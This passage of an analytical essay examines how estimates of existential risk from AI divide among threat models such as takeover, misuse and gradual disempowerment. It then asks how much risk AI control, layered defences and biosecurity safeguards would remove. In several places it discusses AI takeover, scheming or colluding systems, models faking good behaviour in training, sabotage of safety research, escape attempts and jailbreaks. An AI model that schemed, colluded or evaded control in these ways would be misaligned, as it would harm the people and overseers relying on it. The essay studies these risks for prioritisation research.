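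The medians can hide strong opinions. Suppose that five researchers each have a different favorite among the five named scenarios. Each gives 60% to the favorite, 5% to each of the other four, and 20% to "other". Every named scenario then gets one answer of 60% and four of 5%, so its median is 5%. Readers who saw only the published medians would think that none of the researchers had a strong view.

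The medians in this example add up to only 45% (five times 5%, plus 20%), although each researcher's answers add up to 100%. The means, 16% for each named scenario and 20% for "other", do add up to 100%. Medians need not, because the middle answers for different scenarios usually come from different people. In the real survey, the medians added up to between 70% and 83%, while the means (15–18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other") added up to roughly 100%.

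For the same reason, adding up the medians for a group of scenarios doesn't give the typical view of the group. The superintelligence, influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and their medians add up to at most 37.5%. But when Clarke, Carlier and Schuett added up each respondent's answers for the three scenarios, the median sum was 50%, which is a better measure of the share of risk a typical respondent attributed to misaligned AI. A researcher who gave both this share and the median estimate of 10% for total risk would put the absolute risk from misaligned AI at 5%, about the same as Carlsmith's first estimate.

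Most respondents had little confidence in their answers. The median confidence rating was 2, on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die). Since their first year in the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario. They may have come to think it less plausible, or they may only have started to take other scenarios seriously, which also lowers its share. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years.

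### How far the 2020 answers still apply

The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and its categories do not match current debates. Respondents who feared that a small group would use obedient AI to seize power had to count this as misuse, the same category as terrorism. Those who feared gradual disempowerment had to choose between "easy-to-measure goals" and "other".

Respondents may also have differed in what they counted as an existential catastrophe due to AI. The survey defined it as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seems to cover a nuclear war in 2050 that aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it in time. One of the survey's authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. Respondents who included them were dividing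 up a larger total risk, more of which could come from war, than respondents who counted only harm that AI brings about.

No later survey seems to have asked safety researchers for conditional shares. The closest was in May 2021, when a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote to about 117 people, many of them at the same organizations. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 who answered gave a median of 30% and a mean of about 40%.

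That median for misaligned AI alone is three times what the 2020 respondents gave for AI catastrophes of every kind. Part of the gap may come from who chose to reply, and part probably comes from the wording of the question. One respondent noted that "drastically less than it could have been" might describe a future that is far better than the present but could have been better still. Others said their numbers were unstable, or they would have answered differently under another reading of the question.

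A more recent survey covered 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of leaders in the field. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The organizers asked which threats should get more or less effort, but not how much of this risk comes from each threat. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on the threat of humans using AI to take over. On average, attendees wanted slightly less work on takeovers by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected human-level AI after 2032.

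This does not mean they thought a human takeover more likely. Someone who puts misaligned takeover at 15% and human takeover at 5% could still want the next researcher to work on human takeover if 19 of every 20 researchers already work on misaligned takeover. A critic of the survey said that widely read memos at the event had promoted the issue of human takeover, and that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. The organizers replied that attendees had voted for those memos and that many had probably answered before reading them. Other recent expert surveys cover different questions. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers harms over five years.

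### Christiano's separation of takeover, death and lasting loss

Estimates that Paul Christiano published in 2023 show how much the answer depends on which outcome is being estimated. He defined an AI takeover as a future in which AI systems govern the world and do not share human values or care much about helping people. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How Christiano arrived at it |
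|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, plus 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, plus 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, plus 9% deaths without a takeover, plus 15% other lasting damage |

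The last 15% covers outcomes such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or people driving themselves crazy during a period of very fast change.

By these figures, half of all takeovers kill most of humanity (11% out of 22%). Takeover accounts for 55% of the risk of mass death (11% out of 20%) and 48% of the risk of lasting damage (22% out of 46%). Someone could accurately quote Christiano's "probability of doom" as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, and the choice changes both the size of the risk and takeover's share of it.

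The 46% is supposed to cover ten years, but it includes all of the 7% for takeovers "some day further down the line". If those all came after the ten years, the total would fall to 39% and takeover's share to 38%. The discrepancy probably matters little, because Christiano said his numbers have half a significant figure. He also said that on different days he might give 33%, 50% or 66% for the same thing, and that only the 15% had much to do with his work.

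Estimates of takeover risk also depend on how takeover is defined. Christiano defines it by who governs in the end, so a slow handover to AI systems that care little for people could count. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, requires misaligned AIs to seize effectively all power, and excludes power they get by paying or trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the bargain. If people sell control bit by bit, that may not be a takeover under Greenblatt's definition, so using it could move some gradual disempowerment out of the takeover category without anyone changing a forecast.

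Christiano may no longer hold the 2023 numbers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The 2023 takeover figure had no timeframe, so we cannot tell from it how much of this concern is new.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

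Most recent estimates in the news are for total risk and aren't divided among threat models. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates can't be compared directly because they cover different periods and only Williams's is conditional on what governments and companies do.

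Such a total may include threats other than losing control of AI. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes an unintended loss of control as the researchers' main concern, which is some reason to read the total as the probability of that threat alone. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* repeats a list of estimates for extinction through loss of control over superintelligence that includes Dario Amodei's 10–25%, with a note that his figure includes intentional misuse.

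In 2026 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and called takeover the main reason he expects massive loss of life in that period. He mostly agrees with Greenblatt's guesses about what would follow. Given a takeover, Greenblatt expects about half of the people now alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction over the following 300 years at about 25%. Combining Shlegeris's 35% with Greenblatt's 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction through takeover (0.35 × 0.25) and a 26% chance of a takeover that some humans survive. On these numbers, counting only extinction leaves out about three quarters of the takeover risk.

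Others attribute most of the risk to threats other than misaligned AI. One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. The reviewer puts the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future at perhaps 8%, so misaligned AI accounts for about a quarter of the total. The reviewer also thinks most of the expected loss comes from futures that are merely much worse than they could be, which neither figure includes.

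A reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts about 40% on something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, but about 10% on direct takeover by scheming AI, after allowing for measures to control it. The reply may disagree with the original essay less than it seems to. The essay considered disempowerment of everyone despite solved alignment only a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power, but the reply's 40% covers both outcomes. Not all of the 40% need be existential, because democracy could be lost and later recovered.

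The highest figure of this kind comes from *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, which gives a probability of more than 50% to stable autocracy as the default outcome. The estimate relies on a simulation of how fast AI replaces workers, in which the time to intervene runs out around 2027. The author expects to be wrong in specific ways and asks for criticism of the model's assumptions. Even if the model is right, the forecast applies only if the world stays on its present course, and readers still have to judge whether the autocracy would be permanent and bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

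These breakdowns come from people who chose to publish them, mostly in a sentence or two, so they show the range of informed opinion but not how common each view is. A project from the 2026 AI Safety Camp tries to make such estimates easier to compare. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes an online tree in which readers enter their own probabilities. Each branching point uses the same rule:

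P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe | A) + P(not A) × P(catastrophe | not A)

A reader might think there is an 80% chance that AI makes a catastrophe more likely, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The total chance of catastrophe is then 12% + 1% = 13%, and about 92% of it comes from worlds where AI raises the risk. A second post, also called *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, explains that the branches at each level exclude one another, so no future is counted twice. This avoids the overlap that was a problem in the 2020 survey.

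The branches divide scenarios by whether they involve one AI or many, and by whether the AIs expect the harm they cause. This doesn't separate takeover from misuse, since an obedient system that knowingly helps terrorists falls on the same branch as a hostile superintelligence. Some readers also found that the branches left out the questions that drive their own estimates, such as how fast AI will improve and whether governments will agree on a ban.

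Building the tree led its makers to think it considerably more likely that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI would cause a catastrophe by mistake, which is a neglected scenario. The site also offers ready-made worldviews of well-known figures, but an AI generated these from public statements and those people have not endorsed them, so they are not evidence of what those people believe.

### What language models answer

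The 241 language models in Kauk's November 2026 study gave a median estimate of 10% for the risk. In 88% of their answers, the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe was "rogue AI", meaning loss of control over AI. It was an AI race in 10%, organizational failures in 1%, and malicious use in almost none.

The models had to choose exactly one of the four categories that Hendrycks and colleagues use, so the result may look more lopsided than the models' underlying views. If every model gave 40% to rogue AI, 35% to an AI race, 15% to organizational failures and 10% to malicious use, all of them would name rogue AI and the result would be 100%, even though each gave the other three causes a combined 60%. The 88% is the share of answers that named rogue AI, so it doesn't estimate rogue AI's conditional share.

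The choice of categories also favored rogue AI. The prompt's rogue AI category included pursuing flawed objectives, seeking power and deceiving people, which covers most of the three misaligned scenarios from 2020. A researcher who gave those three scenarios 50%, as the median respondent did then, would almost certainly have named rogue AI too. The models' near-unanimous choice of rogue AI is therefore compatible with the evenly spread medians of the human survey. Gradual disempowerment, however, fell mostly under the AI race category, where the prompt mentioned dependence on AI and the displacement of humanity.

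The models' short explanations of their answers fit Kauk's view that the models mostly repeat published opinion. Of the explanations, 18% cited polls, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, and other answers may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. Newer models' answers were also more similar to one another, as one would expect if the models are trained on increasingly similar text.

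A simple formula shows how little such agreement adds. If n answers are equally reliable and any two of them have correlation r, their average is only as informative as this number of independent answers:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, their answers count as about two independent answers. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it would have to be very low for the 241 answers to count as even a few dozen.

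The models' median of 10% also matches the latest median among human researchers, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. That result can't explain every model's answer, because half of the models were released before 5 March 2026. Their answers could still reflect older sources, such as Ord's estimate or the 2023 survey's median for loss of control. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* points out that the researchers' 10% isn't tied to a date. The models' figure isn't either, so neither can be compared with Hubinger's estimate for the next decade.

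Kauk sees two signs that the models may be doing more than averaging. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer raised the upper end of their range but barely changed their best guess. An equally good explanation is that more capable models have learned more of the safety literature, whose authors tend to be worried. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from training to see whether the answers persist, which would be a much better test than asking more models.

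### Which rankings survive a change of definition

The results are difficult to put side by side, since few of them use the same condition or the same categories.

| Date | Who answered | Condition | Categories and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett) | AI has caused an existential catastrophe | Five scenarios: medians 10–12.5% each. Other: 20%. Three misaligned scenarios together: 50% |
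| May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | None | Future drastically worse because AI does not do what its deployers intended: median 30% |
| 2023 | Christiano | None for takeover; otherwise within 10 years of powerful AI | Takeover 22%, other mass death 9%, other lasting damage 15% |
| 2025 or later | Reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | None | Misaligned AI 2.6%, other uses of AI about 8% |
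| 2025 or later | Author of the reply on gradual disempowerment | None | Direct takeover about 10%, gradual disempowerment or concentrated power about 40% |
| February 2026 | 59 Summit attendees | Before 2100 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment: median 25%, undivided |
| 2026 | Shlegeris | Within 10 years | Takeover about 35%; about a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, on Greenblatt's guess |
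| November 2026 | 241 language models (Kauk) | Catastrophe has occurred; name one main cause | Rogue AI 88% of answers, AI race 10%, organizational failures 1%, malicious use 0% |

The claim that a single superintelligence is the most likely threat has the least support. In 2020, that scenario had no clear lead even among people who worked on AI risk professionally, and later results mostly combine it with other kinds of misaligned AI.

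The evidence better supports a wider claim, that misaligned AI of all kinds is the largest category. This fits the 2020 survey, Christiano's estimates for both mass death and lasting damage, and Shlegeris's view. But it often depends on how the alternatives are grouped. Christiano gives takeover 22% and everything else 24%, so takeover is the largest category if the rest is divided into deaths and other damage, but slightly smaller than the rest combined. Two of the breakdowns contradict the claim outright. I would call it a common view among safety researchers, with good support for misaligned AI being the largest category but weak support for it being most of the risk.

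Rankings that put concentrated power or gradual disempowerment first depend heavily on counting futures in which people survive. One reply gives those threats 40% and direct takeover 10%. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, the extinction risk from takeover is 2.5%. The other threats would carry a higher extinction risk only if they ended in extinction more than one time in sixteen. That could happen if people eventually lost access to food and energy, but a ruling group would have little reason to kill everyone, and its own members would survive. A researcher who accepts all these forecasts but counts only extinction may therefore rank takeover above the other threats.

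The definition of existential catastrophe can also determine whether a takeover that leaves people alive counts as one. Some people would be content if misaligned AI left humans the solar system and took the rest of the reachable universe. Under Bostrom's definition, this could still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost nearly all of its potential. One participant in the debate about definitions points out that an optimist who puts "doom" at 10–20% might put existential catastrophe at 90% or more by this stricter standard. Takeover would then account for far more of the total risk, even though the optimist expects people to go on living comfortably.

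## How much of the total risk can one solution remove?

A solution usually removes less risk than its target threat contributes to the total. It misses some cases and fails in others, and some of the worlds it saves later suffer a different disaster. It can also remove more risk than expected if success against one threat makes another easier to handle. Estimates of coverage, the fraction of total existential risk that a solution removes, have to account for all of these effects.

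### A first estimate

The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers for each threat and adds the results:

coverage = sum over all threats of (conditional share × reach × effectiveness)

A solution's reach is the fraction of catastrophes from a given threat in which the solution would be in place. Its effectiveness is the fraction of those catastrophes that it would prevent.

Suppose the largest AI companies adopt a monitoring system that detects and blocks dangerous behavior by their models and users. A researcher who gives AI takeover half of the total risk might fill in the formula like this, with invented numbers:

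| Threat | Share | Reach | Effectiveness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| Engineered pandemics | 30% | 40% | 50% | 6% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| All threats | 100% | | | 22% |

If the total risk is 20%, the monitoring system lowers it to 15.6%. A colleague might agree about how far the system reaches and how well it works, but assign 20% of the risk to takeover, 20% to pandemics and 60% to gradual disempowerment. By her estimate, coverage is only 13%. She values the system less only because she divides the risk differently among threat models.

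It is easy to overestimate a solution's reach by counting the AI systems it covers instead of the potential catastrophes. Monitoring might cover 95% of all AI use but only 40% of attempts to build a weapon, since attackers will look for a model that nobody monitors.

The coverage of several solutions doesn't simply add up either. If two solutions each independently prevent half of the same set of catastrophes, together they prevent 75% of them rather than 100%.

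### When one danger follows another

The formula treats every prevented catastrophe as a permanent success, which is wrong if the survivors then face another danger. Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, uses a model with two stages, early transformative AI and then superintelligence, to argue that most of the risk comes from superintelligence. If the early stage has risk a, and the late stage has risk b for worlds that reach it, then:

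total risk = a + (1 − a) × b

If a = 10% and b = 20%, then 10 out of 100 worlds fail at the early stage. Of the 90 that get through, 18 fail at the late stage, so 28 fail in total. The early stage accounts for 10 of the 28, or 36%.

A perfect solution to the early risk would rescue ten worlds, but two of them would later fail when they face superintelligence. The number of lost worlds would therefore drop from 28 to 20, a cut of 29%. A perfect solution to the late stage would cut the losses from 28 to 10, or by 64%, which is that stage's full share because nothing comes after it. The two cuts add up to only 93% because two worlds need both solutions.

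To correct the first estimate, then, multiply the contribution from the early stage by (1 − b), the chance that a rescued world survives what comes later. The correction is small if the later danger is small and enormous if it isn't:

| Late risk (b), with a = 10% | Total risk | Early stage's share | Total with early risk removed | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 36% | 20% | 29% |
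| 50% | 55% | 18% | 50% | 9% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 10% | 99% | 0.1% |

The last row is close to Wentworth's view. He calls a 2–20% chance that early systems scheme successfully "pretty sensible", but expects superintelligence to kill or disempower humanity with high probability unless people first solve some hard technical problems. With the numbers in that row, perfect safety at the early stage barely changes the total risk. It raises the chance of survival from 0.9% to 1%, which an advocate could describe much more favorably as an increase of one ninth.

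The calculation so far holds b fixed, but success at the early stage might change it. Companies that keep early systems under control could, for example, use them for safety research. If removing the early risk also lowers b from 20% to 15%, the total falls from 28% to 15%, a cut of 46%, which is more than the early stage's whole share.

When b is 99%, such side benefits matter far more than the direct effect. Removing the early risk adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, while lowering b to 98% adds 0.9 points even if the early risk stays the same.

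### What equal spending would buy

One commenter on Wentworth's post accepted the two stages, put numbers on them, and concluded that both deserve billions of dollars. He assumed that a given sum buys the same gain in log-odds at either stage. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of failing, and log-odds are their natural logarithm. On this scale, a rise from 1% to about 2% equals a rise from 33% to 50%, since both double the odds. The assumption makes some sense, because it is hard to turn a project that is nearly certain to fail into a likely success.

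The commenter supposed that a billion dollars spent on controlling early systems would cut a from 10% to 5%, and that the same sum spent on aligning superintelligence would cut b from 99% to 98%. Overall survival would rise from 0.9% to 0.95% in one case and to 1.8% in the other. He called each step one unit of log-odds, though both are closer to a doubling of the odds. A full natural unit multiplies the odds by about 2.72:

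| Late risk (b), with a = 10% | Survival now | One unit spent on the early stage | One unit spent on the late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| 50% | 45% | 48% | 66% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.96% | 2.4% |

This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks work on the early stage is worthless, but it doesn't change Wentworth's ranking. With 8 billion people at stake, a billion dollars that raises survival by 0.05 percentage points saves four million lives in expectation, at $250 each. On the same assumptions, a billion dollars for the late stage saves 72 million, at about $14 each. A funder who can't afford both should still fund the late stage first.

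For small improvements, the ratio between the two gains has a simple form. If S is the overall chance of survival, a small gain in log-odds at one stage raises S by:

S × (risk at that stage) × (gain in log-odds)

The benefit is therefore proportional to the risk at each stage, so with a = 10% and b = 99% it is about ten times as large at the late stage. The ratio is even higher for larger steps, because the early stage soon has little risk left to remove.

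Work on the early stage would be the better investment if a dollar bought more than ten times as much progress there, which could be true. Another commenter mentions that control research might deserve priority because it may be more tractable than the alternatives or produce useful results sooner. But nobody has measured how much a billion dollars would change the log-odds at either stage, and assuming the changes are equal is a starting point for when we know nothing about the difference.

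### Why layers of defense multiply

Stages add up because failing at either one is fatal. Safeguards against a single threat can work the other way, when a disaster has to get past all of them. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three such layers:

- Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting.
- Response stops it from reaching a global scale.
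- Resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to recover from it.

Let c be the chance that a threat gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. The risk of extinction is:

p = c × g × e

If c = 20%, g = 50% and e = 10%, the risk is their product, 1%. Halving any of the three lowers the risk to 0.5%, but equal absolute reductions have unequal effects. Lowering c by ten percentage points halves the risk, lowering g by ten points cuts it by a fifth, and lowering e by ten points eliminates it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor people can halve the most times for a given amount of money.

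A factor close to 100% is usually a poor target. If a large asteroid strikes the Earth, for instance, people can do little to keep the damage local, so g is close to 100%. Money is better spent on finding and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food supplies for the aftermath.

Resilience may be just as hard to improve against a hostile AI that hunts down survivors and anticipates their plans. A self-sufficient shelter might therefore work reasonably well against pandemics but hardly at all against an AI takeover. It would do nothing about gradual disempowerment.

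Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three layers when each has a decent chance of working, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer run out, and then the next dollar does more good elsewhere. This advice is for large budgets, since a small organization may spend all its money before it exhausts the cheap improvements to a single layer.

### When the layers fail together

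The equation p = c × g × e always holds, because g and e are conditional on the earlier failures. But the assumption that g and e stay the same when someone lowers c may be wrong. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't considered how the layers interact.

Suppose there are two layers. In 5% of cases a common cause, such as a government that ignores every warning, disables both of them. In the remaining cases each fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. The chance that both fail is:

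0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5.95%

If engineers halve the independent failures of one layer, the total risk falls by 8%, to 5.475%. Someone who assumed the layers were independent would have expected a 50% cut. The improved layer stops more of the ordinary failures, so a larger share of the disasters that get past it also disable the other layer.

Alignment techniques can also fail together, like the copies of one model with a hidden flaw discussed earlier. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time protect no better than one if their failures are perfectly correlated. A single technique that failed only 1% of the time would then be safer than all ten combined.

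To see how much the weaknesses of real alignment techniques overlap, Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden jumps in capability, AI systems colluding with one another, or systems learning early in training to fake good behavior. They found that the techniques easiest to use with today's models share almost all of their weaknesses. These techniques include training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weak supervisor to train a stronger system. All three rely on much the same training process and on the assumption that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.

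Other techniques differ more in what could make them fail. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Dung and Mai think debate might expose a system that is faking, but could fail if the two debaters colluded. Representation engineering, which finds and edits patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In their analysis, the only one of the seven conditions that clearly threatens both techniques is a model behaving well in training and then generalizing in a dangerous way.

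Dung and Mai call these theoretical judgments highly exploratory. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. The table also doesn't show how often any of the shared weaknesses will occur. Still, the general result seems likely to hold, because methods built on the same training process have obvious ways to fail together.

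An unreliable technique can remove more risk than a reliable one if its failures are independent of those of existing safeguards. Suppose an existing safeguard fails in 10% of cases. A new technique that fails in exactly the same cases adds no protection, while one that fails half the time, but independently of the existing safeguard, lowers the combined failure rate to 5%.

Common causes can also lie outside the technology. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one. A war or a collapse of trust in government could then weaken all three layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors, and illustrate them with the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became so crowded that planes had to taxi on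 the runway used for takeoff, where two of them collided. The attack contributed to the collision only by disabling a safeguard, the separate taxi route, that would have prevented it.

Shared assumptions are a less visible common cause of failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes an electrical fault in 2008 at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, that released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow was substantially greater than the worst case an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. If engineers design several barriers around the same worst case, a more severe event may overwhelm all of them at once, however carefully they built each one.

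Removing a common cause can be very valuable because a common cause can make several layers of protection fail at once. In the example with two layers, eliminating the government's 5% failure would cut the joint risk by 83%, to 1%. In the coverage formula, measures of this kind may have a modest effect on each threat but reach nearly all of them. If takeover makes up half the risk, a reform that made every catastrophe 10% less likely would have the same coverage as a solution that prevented a fifth of takeovers.

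### Side effects

A solution can also raise some risks, and those increases count as negative contributions in the formula. Commenters on Wentworth's post suggested several possible side effects of AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from causing catastrophes even if they are misaligned and trying to do so.

The most common worry was that control techniques, which get useful work out of untrustworthy AI, would help companies build superintelligence faster as well as make it safe. Suppose that alignment research needs six more years and superintelligence will take five. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, superintelligence still comes first, by about five weeks instead of a year. Control would change the order only if it sped up safety research more than other research, or came with an agreement to slow down.

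Preventing sabotage by scheming AI systems might help safety research most if those systems mainly sabotage safety work, where poor results are harder to spot. One commenter disputed this, arguing that a superintelligence might be as dangerous to earlier AI systems as to people, which would give those systems little reason to help build it.

The two-stage model shows how large a side effect has to be before a solution backfires. If the early risk a is 10% and the later risk b is 20%, removing a does more harm than good if it raises b above 28%. If b starts at 99%, the threshold is 99.1%, so even a slight acceleration could cancel the benefit.

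Another worry was that control would prevent the minor disasters that might frighten people into acting. Suppose that worlds that survive the early stage have a 30% chance of such an accident, and that an accident halves b. If b is otherwise 20%, it averages 17%, and the total risk is 25.3%. Control that prevents every early accident and catastrophe lowers the total to 20%, so it is still worth having. If b is otherwise 99%, however, the same control raises the total risk from about 86% to 99%.

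The second result depends on an accident halving a risk of 99%, which is a lot to expect when competition between companies and countries might continue regardless. Control can also produce warnings without anyone being hurt, because a company that catches its system trying to escape can show people the evidence. The worry seems more serious for safeguards that block bad behavior without recording or reporting it.

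### Where the next dollar should go

Coverage measures the total effect of a solution compared with not having it. That is the right figure for a company deciding whether to abolish its monitoring system, but a funder deciding where to put the next ten million dollars needs to know how much more risk that money would remove, which depends on what others have already spent.

In the earlier example, someone puts misaligned takeover at 15% and human takeover at 5%. Suppose that work on misaligned takeover receives $500 million a year, work on human takeover receives $10 million, and each doubling of the money spent on a threat cuts its risk by a tenth. Another $10 million would double spending on human takeover and remove half a percentage point of risk. The same amount would increase spending on misaligned takeover by 2% and remove less than 0.05 points. The money would therefore remove about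 eleven times as much risk if it went to human takeover.

The size of a threat still matters. On the same assumption, returns are equal when spending on each threat is proportional to its remaining risk, so misaligned takeover should end up with roughly three times as much money as the smaller threat. In this example it has fifty times as much. The size of a threat is a rough guide to how large its field should eventually be, and comparing that with the field's present size shows where to spend next. This guide fails if progress on one threat costs much more than progress on the other.

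Arguments about priorities often treat these questions as one. Buck Shlegeris wrote in his reply to Wentworth that the case against control had not persuaded him that control should receive less than, say, 20% of all AI safety research effort. Someone who agreed with him exactly would want to expand control research if it received 5% today and shrink it if it received 40%. Shlegeris also said that he had never justified a detailed estimate of control's importance, partly because that would require forecasting how companies would react if scheming systems escaped.

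## How much do safeguards on today's models reduce the risk?

Researchers have come closest to putting numbers into the coverage formula in biology. Forecasters have estimated how much AI could add to the risk of a human-caused epidemic and how much of that increase two safeguards would remove. A laboratory trial has since tested how much AI helps beginners. According to the forecasts, the safeguards would work well wherever they applied, but many AI models and nearly all specialized biological tools lack them. For AI risks in general, a survey of 272 experts suggests that moderate efforts could roughly halve several of the worst risks over five years, though its definition of catastrophe includes many events that would be far from existential.

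### Forecasts about two safeguards

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%.

Participants then considered 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a given level of skill by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests knowledge of how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. In that scenario, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. Some of the other skills raised it about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

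To estimate the value of safeguards, the institute used a different scenario, in which AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesize living influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that world at 1.25%. Participants then supposed that two measures were in place:

- The most capable models have to be proprietary, so that nobody outside the company can download them, and companies protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
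- Major economies require companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order to screen their customers and check orders for suspicious requests.

With both measures, the estimate fell to 0.4%. If these annual risks stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the measures, 4% with them, and 3% at the original baseline.

The institute's summary states a figure only for the two measures together, which cut the risk by 68%. If they were equally effective and worked independently, each would cut it by a fraction x such that:

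1.25% × (1 − x)² = 0.4%

This gives x = 43%, so either measure alone would leave a risk of about 0.7%. The real split could be much less even. The assumption of independence has some basis, because the first measure blocks an attacker's access to advice and the second blocks access to materials.

Together, the two measures cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which is 89% of the 0.95 points that AI adds. But DNA screening would also stop some attackers who never use AI, so 89% overstates how much of AI's contribution the measures remove. If screening lowered the risk without AI from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 points after both measures, and they would have removed 79% of its contribution.

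Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests in April 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the annual risk had already risen fivefold. TIME reported in July 2025 that the institute planned to ask the same experts again, to see whether their estimates had risen as predicted. People who misjudged the speed of AI by five years or more may also have misjudged what a high score on this test would mean in practice.

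### What beginners could do in a laboratory

According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This test measures the quality of advice, but someone still has to carry the advice out, and METR reports that it remained unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

A randomized trial tested this from June to August 2025. Researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and inserting DNA into cells so that they produced a virus not known to cause disease. About half the participants could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic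 and Google DeepMind, some with their biological safeguards removed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 5.2% of the group with AI (four people) completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it (five people). The difference could easily be due to chance. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 more detailed measures. The results make an improvement of more than about 2.6 times unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

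Novices gained far more from AI when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without. Some of the difference between the two studies is presumably because laboratory work requires manual skill, which a chatbot can explain but can't give to a novice. Scale AI, which took part in the computer study, also reports that the best model alone often outperformed novices who used models. Novices are therefore held back partly by how they use the models, so AI could become more useful to them even without knowing more biology.

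The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result. Most expected AI to help a good deal:

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

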